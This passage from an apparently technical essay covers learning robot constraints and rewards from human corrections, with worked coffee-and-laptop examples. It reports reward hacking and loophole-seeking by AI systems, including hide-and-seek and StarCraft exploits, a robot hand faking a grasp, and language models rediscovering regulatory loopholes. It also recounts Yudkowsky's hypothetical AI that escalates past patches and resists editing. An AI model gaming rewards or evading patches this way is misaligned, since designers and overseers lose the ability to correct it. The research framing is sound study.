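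It therefore matters who or what selects the features. Several recent systems use a language model to do this. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from a spoken correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The language model adds missing features, broadens narrow ones (from laptops to electronics, for example), and removes those that seem irrelevant. In a simple navigation test, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a missing feature was the only problem, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues (a different Hwang) use a language model to mark which parts of the state matter for an instruction, and train the reward network to ignore the rest. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) do not change the learned reward. Their language model infers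 the purpose behind the demonstrations, such as keeping liquids away from things that water can damage, and treats a new object as if it were the training object with the same role.

Like a designer's prior, a language model's general knowledge can be wrong about a particular person. If the language model removes a feature that this person cares about, the robot again fails to represent what the person is correcting, as in the phone example.

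Adding features also makes it harder to detect that one is still missing. Bobu and colleagues warn that if the set of objectives is flexible enough, one of them will fit almost any single input, so the confidence estimate stays high when it should fall. A robot with features for the center, the mat and a dozen other things could fit some explanation to nearly every push. To reveal that it had no feature for phones, the corrections would have to come from scenes varied enough that no wrong explanation fit them all.

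## Using a correction as a hard constraint

When a person pushes the coffee away from the laptop, the update rules described so far increase the penalty for passing over the laptop. But the person may have meant a stricter rule, that the robot should never carry coffee over a laptop, however long the detour. A *hard constraint* is a condition the robot may never violate, no matter how much reward it gives up. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some requirements, such as a car not hitting pedestrians, are more naturally expressed as hard constraints than as penalties.

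The robot's task then has two parts:

maximize R(τ), subject to: no state or action in τ belongs to C

C is the forbidden set. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) states the problem in this form. It also assumes that the robot is given R in advance and that R contains no penalty for entering C. In the coffee example, R would be the negative of the path length. The robot would then need to know only whether each thing it might pass over is forbidden, and would no longer need the weights a and b.

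### Inferring what a person must have ruled out

If someone who wants short paths takes a long one, every shorter path they could have taken must break some rule. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds a method on this inference. In scene A, a push onto the detour implies that the shorter straight path is off limits. A program learning from a full demonstration has to search for the shorter paths, but one learning from a correction already has the robot's original plan.

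Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and mark each one 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. The marks along a demonstrated path must add up to 0, and those along a path that scores better on the objective than the demonstrated one must add up to at least 1. They then look for a set of marks that satisfies all these conditions.

One test of this method used a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations leave 256 if the learner uses only the fact that the demonstrated cells are safe, and 3 if it also uses the paths that the demonstrator avoided even though they scored better on the task's objective. No further demonstration can separate those three, because they differ in two cells and no task has a better-scoring path that passes through only one of the two.

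Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner may be able to identify only the edge of an unsafe region. To prove a cell unsafe, it needs a path that scores better than the demonstrated one and crosses no other unsafe cell. The position just before that cell on the path is safe, so the cell lies within one step of a safe position. If the arm moves 2 centimeters per step, the learner can prove at most the outer 2 centimeters of the region unsafe.

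Scobee and Sastry use probabilities instead of strict logic. They assume the usual noisily rational person, except that paths through the forbidden set have a probability of zero:

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. Forbidding high-reward paths reduces Z(C), which makes the demonstrated paths more probable. The constraints that best explain the demonstrations therefore forbid as much as possible of what an unconstrained person would probably have done, without forbidding anything the person did.

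Taken literally, this rule forbids everything that nobody has demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time (on a state, an action or a feature) and stopping when the next one would improve the fit to the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit could be excellent even though many of the inferred constraints were false. The method also missed a true constraint on a diagonal move away from the goal, because hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed.

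In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method found the obstacle in the middle, though not every square of it, and also forbade three empty squares.

### Several prohibitions fit the same correction

A noisily rational person with no constraints would choose the detour in scene A with probability e⁻¹² / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), or about 12 percent. Because the straight path crosses both the laptop and the center, forbidding either or both raises this to 100 percent. The table shows the result of each prohibition in the four earlier scenes. The laptop lies under the detour in scene B, and in the shifted scene the straight path crosses the laptop but not the center.

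| Prohibition | Scene A | Scene B | Shifted scene | No laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never over the laptop | Detour | Straight | Detour | Straight |
| Never over the center | Detour | Detour (wrong) | Straight (wrong) | Detour (wrong) |
| Never over either | Detour | No permitted path | Detour | Detour (wrong) |

If only the center is forbidden, the robot carries coffee over the laptop in two scenes, as did the robot that put the whole correction on the center's weight. If both the center and the laptop are forbidden, the robot has no permitted path in scene B. The robot with a penalty of 3 on each took the straight path there, as the person wanted.

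*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls the problem ill-posed by definition, because many sets of constraints can describe the same trajectories. A common remedy is to prefer small sets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an objective that weighs the probability of the demonstrations against the number of constraints. In scene A, this would eliminate the double prohibition but would not choose between the laptop and the center, because each counts as one constraint.

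Peng and Billard let the user make the choice by setting a threshold. Their method considers paths that earn more reward than the demonstrations and forbids the states on them whose distance to the nearest demonstrated state exceeds the threshold. The robot becomes more cautious as the threshold falls, and at zero it avoids nearly every state the demonstrator did not visit. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) instead keeps all the constraints that fit the demonstrations (the counterpart of the consistent reward set) and accounts for the remaining uncertainty when planning.

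### Learning a constraint from the direction of a push

All of these methods learn from demonstrations. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, learn a constraint from corrections made while the robot is moving, and use only their direction. Someone correcting a car can indicate "left" without indicating how far. The robot knows the cost of its task and represents the constraint as a weighted sum of features that must not rise above zero:

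g(τ) = φ₀(τ) + θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ) ≤ 0

The robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. It starts with a box containing every combination of weights it treats as possible, and acts on one near the middle.

If the person behaves as Xie and colleagues assume, the robot can infer two things about the weights from a correction. The push points, on average, toward a lower task cost or a larger safety margin, and the margin counts for more as the robot gets closer to the boundary. The person also steps in before it is too late, so the short path the robot was planning is still within the safe region. Chou and colleagues' method instead treats a rejected path as one that breaks a rule. Learning from pushes therefore requires knowing whether people usually intervene before a violation or because of one.

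Each of the two conditions restricts the weights to a half-space, and the robot discards the combinations outside them. It then moves to the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside what remains. With this choice, every correction removes at least a fraction 1/k of the remaining volume. If the acceptable weights include a ball of volume v and the starting box has volume V, the robot finds acceptable weights within

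K = ln(v / V) / ln(1 − 1/k)

corrections, rounded up. In a simulated pendulum test with two weights, the box was 8 units wide in each direction and the ball had a radius of 0.02. Xie and colleagues give a limit of 17.28 for this test, though their formula with the full area of the disk gives 16. Over 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average, while a method that also used the strength of each correction needed 240. The limit rises steeply with the number of features. For ten features and the same precision, it would be 560.

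The method can also detect that the starting box does not contain the right weights, because its estimate then drifts to the edge of the box. In a pendulum test where the box excluded the right weights, the method stopped after seven corrections. But a wrong constraint that fits every correction causes no such drift, so this check would miss an error like the one with the phone at the center of the table.

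Fifteen people tried the method in two simulated games, steering a drone through a gate and a robot hand through a slot. They then tried it on a real Franka arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving past it. In the games, a trial failed if the person gave up or needed more than 25 corrections.

| Task | Success rate | Corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
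| Robot hand through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water with a real arm | 84.0% | 6.9 |

A successful drone had reached its targets six times in a row without touching the gate. Yet when Xie and colleagues drew the average learned constraint, it matched only the gate's top edge. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing and people nearly always corrected it near the top. The researchers expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate.

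### When the robot does not know the reward

To infer that a path is forbidden because a person avoids it, a robot needs to know what else the person wants. Suppose the person finds the detour quieter and values the quiet at 3 units of length. They would choose the detour even if no rule applied, but a robot that considers only length would conclude that the straight path is forbidden. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, say that it is difficult to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward, or both, so they take the reward as given.

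Some methods partly relax this assumption. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) recovers the constraint together with unknown parameters of the cost. Others still use a simple stand-in for what the person wants. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), for example, focuses on demonstrators who minimize the sum of squared step lengths along their path.

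Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption altogether in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They start from several demonstrators who have different goals but obey the same rules, such as drivers who turn left and right at the same intersection. Each rule limits the average total of some quantity, such as the number of times a driver passes close to other cars on a trip. If one safe driver averages two close passes and another averages four, any mixture of their behavior averages between two and four, so the rule permits it whatever the exact limit is. An average of five might break the rule.

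With many features, the same reasoning applies to the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, which contains every weighted average of them. The robot may do anything whose average features lie inside the hull. Lindner and colleagues prove that all such behavior is safe if the demonstrations are safe, even if the demonstrations are far from optimal. They also prove that the hull is the largest region with this guarantee, because for any behavior outside it, some set of rules would allow all the demonstrations but forbid that behavior.

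In a simulated intersection, the method learned from demonstrations of left and right turns and then had to drive straight. Whenever it found a solution inside the hull, the driving was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. When it found no solution, a default controller kept the car still before the intersection, and it earned no reward. Likewise, if every demonstration for the coffee robot had avoided both the laptop and the center, the hull would exclude crossing either one, and the robot would have no permitted path in scene B. The safety guarantee holds only if every demonstration is safe and the features represent everything the rules refer to.

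### Whether ordinary reward learning does as well

Lindner and colleagues compared their method with several that learned the shared rules as a penalty in the reward. In the intersection, the resulting drivers usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and came too close to other cars. The drivers broke the rules much more often when the learned penalty was combined with a new reward. The researchers suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size.

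They also prove that reward learning can fail in principle. Suppose a rule lets a robot use a corridor on at most half of its trips, and the corridor is quicker. The best policy within the rule chooses the corridor at random with probability one half. A learned reward that makes this policy optimal has to score both routes equally, so a policy that breaks the rule by using the corridor on every trip is also optimal under that reward. This argument applies to limits on averages. If the rule instead bans the corridor and another route exists, a large enough penalty for using the corridor will always produce the right behavior.

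Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come to a more favorable view of reward learning. Most constraint learners based on neural networks search for a cost function c and a multiplier λ, and have the robot maximize

R − λ · c

These methods adjust λ, the weight on the penalty c, until the robot keeps to the constraint. Hugessen and colleagues point out that if the learner may choose any positive multiple of c, it can already choose λ · c, so searching for λ separately adds nothing. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward and an unknown penalty.

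They tested this on five simulated bodies, such as a swimmer and an inverted pendulum, with limits mainly on where each could go. A basic version of reward learning broke the limits less often than an established constraint learner. With three practical changes to the training, it also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two approaches trained their policies with different algorithms, so the researchers do not conclude that reward learning is always better.

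The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues say that the learned penalty is correct only up to a multiplicative constant and that the robot has to find a new multiplier for every new task. In scene A, a penalty of 3 on the laptop is enough to make the robot take a detour that is 2 units longer. If the detour in another room is 5 units longer, a robot with the same penalty carries the coffee over the laptop. A robot that treats the penalty as a constraint raises the multiplier until it no longer crosses the laptop, but only because someone has set the acceptable number of crossings to zero. The correction in scene A doesn't show whether zero is right, because it fits both a person who would accept a detour of up to 4 extra units and one who would accept a detour of any length.

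*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also examines whether a learner could put the constraint into the reward and use a classic reward-learning algorithm. Learned constraints have their own transfer problem, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows. Constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those in which it has already happened. Suppose a heavy arm needs 10 centimeters to stop from full speed and a light one needs 2. A constraint learned from the heavy arm would forbid being within 10 centimeters of an obstacle while approaching it at full speed. That would make the light arm needlessly cautious, while a constraint learned from the light arm would let the heavy one start braking too late.

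### How the two readings fail

Errors in the two readings can lead to different amounts of regret. Suppose the laptop is back at the center, but other objects force the detour to be longer than 12 units. The person with a = 4 prefers the detour if it is no longer than 14 units. A robot that has learned a penalty of 3 switches to the straight path at 13, so it chooses wrongly only when the detour is between 13 and 14 units long, and its regret is at most 1. A robot that never crosses the laptop takes the detour at any length. If the detour is 30 units long, the robot's regret is 16.

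Now suppose the person would never accept coffee over the laptop, perhaps because it holds the only copy of years of work. The hard constraint is then right however long the detour is. The learned penalty of 3 works in scene A, but once the detour is longer than 13, the robot carries the coffee over the laptop, which no saving in length justifies. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* argues for constraints in safety-critical planning because a penalty may "soften" a constraint and allow violations.

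A mistaken correction does more lasting damage when it is treated as a hard constraint than when it updates a reward. Suppose someone accidentally bumps the arm off a straight path across an empty table. With the ordinary reward update, one push in the other direction undoes the error. In Chou and colleagues' method, the first push means that the straight path contains at least one unsafe cell, and the second means that all of its cells are safe, so no way of marking the cells can satisfy both. In Xie and colleagues' method, a wrong push can permanently discard the right weights, and they name wrong corrections as the main cause of failure in their studies. They suggest allowing some slack in each cut or filtering out suspicious corrections first.

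Allowing for mistakes also weakens the evidence from good corrections. Chou and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose path may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best permitted one. Only paths that cost less than the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + δ are certain to be unsafe. If the person in scene A may be off by 20 percent, the limit is 12/1.2 = 10, exactly the cost of the straight path, so the correction no longer proves that any path is unsafe. For a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues therefore assigned a lower probability of being unsafe to paths that cost only slightly less than the demonstrated one.

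Reward learners can also tolerate some bad data. Hugessen and colleagues trained on sets in which 20, 50 or 80 percent of the trajectories contained a violation, and both their method and the constraint learner still ended with almost no violations. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so it can't learn to keep coffee away from the laptop if even one person in a hurry carries coffee over it.

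Corrections can conflict even when each one is right. Suppose one person has taught the robot never to carry coffee over a laptop, and another has taught it never to carry coffee over a phone. If the laptop is at the center and the phone is under the detour, the robot has no permitted path. Scobee and Sastry handle dead ends by also forbidding every action that leads to one, and then every action that leads to those. Here, that would forbid the arm's first movement, so the robot would stay still. A robot with a penalty of 4 on each object would instead carry the coffee over the laptop, because that path totals 14 and the detour totals 16. Stopping is better if someone nearby can move the phone and the robot can stop safely, which is often not possible for a car on a highway.

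Chou and colleagues argue that constraints carry over better than penalties to tasks with different costs, because someone who learns a penalty cannot tell whether a movement avoided it or improved the path in some other way. This advantage holds only if the robot has identified the right constraint and knows the costs of both tasks. If the robot instead learns "never over the center", it will apply that wrong rule in every new room. A prohibition also doesn't specify which of the remaining options the person prefers, so the robot chooses among them using the reward it already had.

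### Soft constraints

*Soft constraints* lie between the two readings, but researchers use the term for two different things. Gaurav and colleagues mean a limit that holds on average. A hard limit of 3 units of energy applies to every run, while a soft one lets some runs use 4 if others use 2. They developed this for settings with chance events, where the robot can rarely eliminate the risk of a violation and a hard constraint could rule out every policy.

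*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) treats a constraint as a learned penalty added to a known reward, for cases such as a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. In its grid experiments, the penalty is 4 for a straight step and 50 for breaking a constraint, so an agent would accept up to 12 extra steps to avoid one violation. The penalty for breaking a constraint is equivalent to the weight a in the coffee example. Unlike in the general reward update, the robot keeps the reward it was given and can only add penalties to it. Glazier and colleagues attach the penalties to features as well as to particular states, so that they carry over to other environments with the same features.

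A hard constraint makes sense when no saving could justify a violation, when the designers know the rest of the reward, and when the robot can usually go another way or stop. It also requires clear evidence of what the rule is about. A single push in scene A does not provide that evidence, but the person could provide it by naming the laptop or by correcting the arm in scene B. A learned penalty is better if people would accept some violations for a good enough reason, or if their corrections are frequent and careless, because later corrections can still change its size. A limit on the average suits energy use or wear, where a good run makes up for a bad one. It does not suit the laptop well, because a limit of one crossing per hundred trips could still allow a crossing that spills the coffee.

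## What an optimizer does when one behavior is blocked

In scene A, the arm had only two paths, so ruling out the straight one made it take the detour. Suppose a software update gives the arm a finer planner, which also finds a path of length 10.2 that passes two centimeters beside the laptop. The robot's objective is still to take the shortest path, and the robot has turned the person's correction into a rule against carrying coffee over the laptop. The new path obeys the rule and is 1.8 units shorter than the detour, so the robot takes it.

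The person did not want this, because they care about keeping coffee off the laptop, and a cup that tips two centimeters away may well spill onto it. The penalty used so far, a single 4 for crossing the laptop, represented that concern well enough when the arm either crossed the laptop or went well around it. Suppose instead that their penalty is 4 times a closeness feature, which is 1 above the laptop, 0.75 at two centimeters and 0 on the detour. The table compares the person's costs with those of four robots.

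| Objective | Straight (10) | Beside the laptop (10.2) | Detour (12) | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's | 14 | 13.2 | 12 | Detour |
| Robot before the correction | 10 | 10.2 | 12 | Straight |
| Robot with a ban on crossing the laptop | Banned | 10.2 | 12 | Beside the laptop |
| Robot with a penalty of 3 for crossing the laptop | 13 | 10.2 | 12 | Beside the laptop |
| Robot with a penalty of 3 × closeness | 13 | 12.45 | 12 | Detour |

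The last three robots all took the detour with the old planner. With the new planner, the robot with the ban has a regret of 1.2, down from 2 before the correction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the general problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. A *nearest unblocked strategy* is the option most like a forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover. If an objective ranks X first and a penalty rules out X, the optimizer tends to choose such an option next.

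In scene B, the robot failed because it had learned a wrong objective that fit the correction. Here, the robot had the wrong objective from the start and kept it. Correcting a learner in varied scenes can narrow the objectives it might learn, but banning more behaviors doesn't change this robot's objective of taking the shortest path. The new failure also occurs in scene A, the only scene where the person had checked the fix.

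### A series of fixes

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI whose programmers gave it the goal of human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and takes out the garbage for landladies. Encouraged, the programmers add computing power, and the AI begins to consider options it could not think of before.

| The AI plans to | The programmers add a penalty for |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
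| Give people cocaine | The other drugs on the current prohibited list |
| Develop a happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate system that gives people heroin | Machines in general forcibly giving people heroin |
| Pay humans to do it | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
| Persuade people to take heroin voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

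After the last fix, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps getting more capable, until nobody can edit it against its will. It then finds that it can alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

Let Oᵢ be the options the AI can think of in round i, and Uᵢ the function it uses to score them. Each round then has two steps:

Xᵢ = the option in Oᵢ with the highest Uᵢ

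Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

The penalty Pᵢ is strongly negative for the behavior the programmers want to exclude and zero for everything else. Right after the fix, the best remaining option in Oᵢ is acceptable. When the AI becomes more capable, Oᵢ grows into Oᵢ₊₁, and the new highest-ranked option Xᵢ₊₁ lies just outside what the penalty covers. The problem persists because, as the second equation shows, the new function ranks any two options that no penalty covers in the same order as the original function.

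An AI can switch to a behavior close to the penalized one without looking for loopholes or resenting the penalty, because options similar to a top-ranked one tend to rank high too. In scene A, the detour is 2 units longer than the straight path. Any permitted path that adds less than 2 units will therefore rank above the detour, and small deviations from the straight path add the least.

Increasing the penalty does not help with options it doesn't cover. A penalty of 400 for crossing the laptop would leave the cost of the path beside it at 10.2.

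### When to expect blocked behavior to return

Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the argument. The AI has to choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search that can find a similar behavior X′ by the same criterion that led it to the blocked behavior X. There have to be so many options, and such complicated ones, that people can't be sure they have described all the relevant ones similar to X. And the AI must lack an exact specification of what people value in the domain.

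He illustrates the last two with board games. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the center square can check every other square and be certain that none of them plays almost the same role. Chess has far too many positions for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of which final positions are wins, so nobody needs an endless series of patches to define good play. A poor early chess program might still replace one bad move with a similar one. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some reason, forbidding that might lead it to move the queen to the left edge.

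The arm with the finer planner meets all three conditions, but the coffee example is mild because the bad paths differ from the good ones only in their distance from the laptop. A keep-out zone as wide as the person wants would end the series of fixes. Yudkowsky expects most human concerns to have many more dimensions. For example, the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, and he doubts that a few patches or labeled examples would capture it.

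Blocking one behavior is more likely to fail when the optimizer has many similar behaviors to choose from. Suppose each behavior similar to the blocked one has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping the ban and still scoring higher than every acceptable option. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with ten such behaviors and over 99 percent with 500.

Alignment researchers call a difficulty *patch-resistant* if they expect it to reappear elsewhere after most simple fixes. Such a difficulty may still have a solution. One can believe that an objective covering everything people value would prevent most nearest unblocked strategies, and also that nobody yet knows how to build one. Yudkowsky recommends letting an AI choose only from kinds of behavior that people have approved, instead of from everything they have not yet banned. Lindner and colleagues' method of staying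 within mixtures of safe demonstrations is similar. With either approach, a robot may have no permitted option in an unfamiliar scene.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees in a comment on the article that maximizing a goal with a list of exceptions looks doomed, but he thinks this makes it unlikely that anyone will build such a system. Yudkowsky replies that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced AI systems will search a rich set of options for the best of anything. Christiano hopes for agents that do what an overseer would approve of, while Yudkowsky expects that these would also turn out to maximize something once someone worked out the design.

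Developers have since built systems much like the one Christiano thought unlikely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model on a learned reward and adds penalties during training. In two tasks, clinical counseling and creative writing, the method introduced penalties at different points over 200 training steps and had to reintroduce some later. Even so, the penalized behaviors were less common than after training on the learned reward alone. A growing list of penalties can therefore be useful even if it is never complete.

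### Cases of repeated patching

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, many involving reward hacking. In one, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek on a playground without boundaries. The hiders learned to win by running away forever while holding a wall behind them. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. Later in training, the seekers exploited the physics simulation to ride on boxes into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push the ramps out of the playground. Blocking one exploit did not stop the agents from finding others. This is better evidence that agents keep searching for exploits than that they switch to the behavior most similar to the blocked one, because riding on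 boxes is not much like running away, and the seekers did it rather than the hiders.

Agents controlling armies in the game StarCraft II exploited two flaws. They earned reward for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. They also moved their units out of the area they were supposed to control, which made the game's own, fairly competent program take over the battle. The researchers fixed both problems, but the collection's two accounts disagree about which came first, so it is unclear whether one exploit replaced the other.

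A single fix was enough in two other cases. A robot hand, trained on people's judgments of video clips, learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that helped people judge depth. In Pokémon Red, an agent earned reward for seeing unfamiliar screens and stayed in the first town, where moving flowers and water kept changing the picture. Its programmer raised the threshold for what counted as unfamiliar, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Both fixes changed what earned reward instead of banning the behavior itself, so similar tricks stopped earning reward too.

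Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning in simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with their later amendments removed. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training. Without being asked to look for loopholes, the model had rediscovered ones matching 61 percent of the real amendments after ten rounds.

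The researchers continued five of the simulations for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Later strategies often scored lower and used the same mechanism in a form that looked more compliant with the new rules. The researchers explain that many of the added rules targeted the visible behavior instead of the mechanism that made that behavior rewarding, and conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. Another language model simulated the consequences and judged which loopholes matched, so the figures don't measure how often this would happen in real institutions. The simulations still show the pattern Yudkowsky predicted, over many more rounds than the anecdotes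 from games.

Penalties can also create new bad behavior. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model whose designers penalized copying, repetition, lack of variety and other things. Together, the penalties outweighed anything the model could gain by writing well. It began to echo its prompts, then its system instructions, and then any familiar text. The designers solved the problem by cutting the penalties by 60 to 75 percent.

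Similar failures can recur even when no optimizer is causing them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of correcting AI coding agents that worked on a personal collection of documents and scripts. Each new automatic check stopped one kind of outdated documentation, and another kind appeared within one to nine days. The agents gained nothing from outdated text. It kept appearing because the files kept changing and no check covered every statement about them. To distinguish this from a nearest unblocked strategy, one has to know whether the new failure serves the same goal as the old one.

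Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported cases in which the company's models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Learning what the patches have in common

Armstrong has proposed using successive patches to an AI's behavior as training data. His example is a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one after the next ban. The robot could learn what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases of any color. Armstrong notes that even the first ban requires some generalization, since it has to apply in every room and in any light. He hopes that with enough varied patches, an AI could also infer restrictions that nobody thought to mention.

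Evidence for a general rule can build up quickly. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the owner minds losing any vase or minds losing only half of the colors, chosen at random from a large number. If the first five colors it breaks all lead to a ban, that result was certain under the first explanation and had a probability of about 1/32 under the second, so the robot should now consider the first about 32 times as likely. A preference for simple rules also favors the first explanation, because "vases" is simpler than a growing list of colors.

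This reply answers Yudkowsky's argument only if the robot learns the right general rule and uses it to choose its actions. Bans issued in scene A fit a rule about the laptop and a rule about the center of the table equally well, so Armstrong's proposal turns the original problem into an underdetermined learning problem. That is an improvement, because a correction in scene B can distinguish the two rules, whereas another ban on a single path would only remove that path.

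Some wrong rules are harder to eliminate because the owner can forbid only the breakages they discover. For example, the rule "don't let the owner find a broken vase" fits every patch. Armstrong himself asks whether an AI could learn from patches without simply learning to manipulate the person who issues them. A preference for simple rules does not reliably exclude the unwanted rule, because it may be the simpler one.

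### Optimizers with few options

A ban can be a complete solution if the robot has no bad option similar to the blocked one, as with the arm's old planner. Many real robots choose from a short list of motions, and engineers can make them safe without solving the general problem.

Some measurements support this reply. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) reports that in the game Snake, a penalty reduced an unwanted behavior by around 93 percent and the average reward by about 1.5 percent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Securing the test environment reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate stayed at about 83 percent. That is a large improvement, but the benchmark tested existing models, and training them further in the secured environment might have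 uncovered other exploits.

A stronger search can find options that a weaker one missed. Liu and colleagues also gave the growing list of rules to a copy of their model that received no further training. That copy found loopholes matching 43 percent of the real amendments, while the trained model matched 61 percent. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that used a better way of exploring and reached a 40 percent success rate at finding a character called the Oracle. The agent made its own character hallucinate until some monster looked like the Oracle, a trick that earlier algorithms had not found.

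Developers can use a strong search to look for what a ban has missed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes an agent whose job was to find exploits in the model's training environments. It found many that the developers had not seen during training, and they kept fixing the environments until it could find no more in any of them. A later model that searches better might start the patching again, as the finer planner did in scene A.

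### Reading the correction as evidence

The most promising reply is that a robot should treat a correction as evidence about what the person wants, not as a ban. If the robot uses the push onto the detour to update its reward function, it changes the objective itself. In the table, the robot with a penalty of 3 × closeness takes the detour even though nobody corrected the path beside the laptop.

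*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) interprets hand-written rewards as He and Dragan do, as evidence from the situations the designer had in mind, and has the robot plan cautiously in new ones. A rule against crossing the laptop, written when the arm had two paths, provides little information about a third path that passes beside it. If the penalty for passing beside the laptop could be anywhere from 0 to 4, the third path could cost up to 14.2. A robot that guards against the worst case would take the detour, which costs 12.

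The result also depends on how the robot uses the evidence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a learned correction term to an existing reward and notes that a wrongly ranked pair can generally be fixed by either raising the reward of the better trajectory or lowering that of the worse one. In scene A, the straight path has a reward of −10, the path beside the laptop −10.2 and the detour −12. Lowering the straight path's reward by 3 makes the path beside the laptop the best, while raising the detour's reward by 3 makes the detour the best. Both changes agree with the person's correction, but the first has the same effect as banning the straight path.

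Even a robot that learns about closeness may pass beside the laptop. The original correction implies a weight on closeness of at least 2, but the detour beats the path beside the laptop only if the weight is above 2.4. If all weights from 0 to 4 were equally likely before the correction, the robot still has a 20 percent chance of passing beside the laptop. One more correction, for passing beside the laptop, would rule out every weight below 2.4, and the robot would then take the detour in scene A with either planner.

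The robot whose only feature is whether a path crosses the laptop cannot learn from that second correction, because the feature is zero for both the detour and the path beside the laptop. Like the robot without a phone feature, it cannot represent what the person wants.

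## Testing the fix by watching new behavior

After a correction changes a robot's reward function, the usual check is to optimize the new reward, by planning or by training a policy, and watch some rollouts. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the *rollout method* and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning.

The robot's behavior depends on both the reward and the program that optimizes it, so the test can mislead people in two ways. A *false negative* is a good reward that fails because the program optimizes it badly. A *false positive* is a wrong reward that passes because it leads to good behavior in the scenes people watched.

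### Good rewards that fail

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a false negative. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps per episode, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

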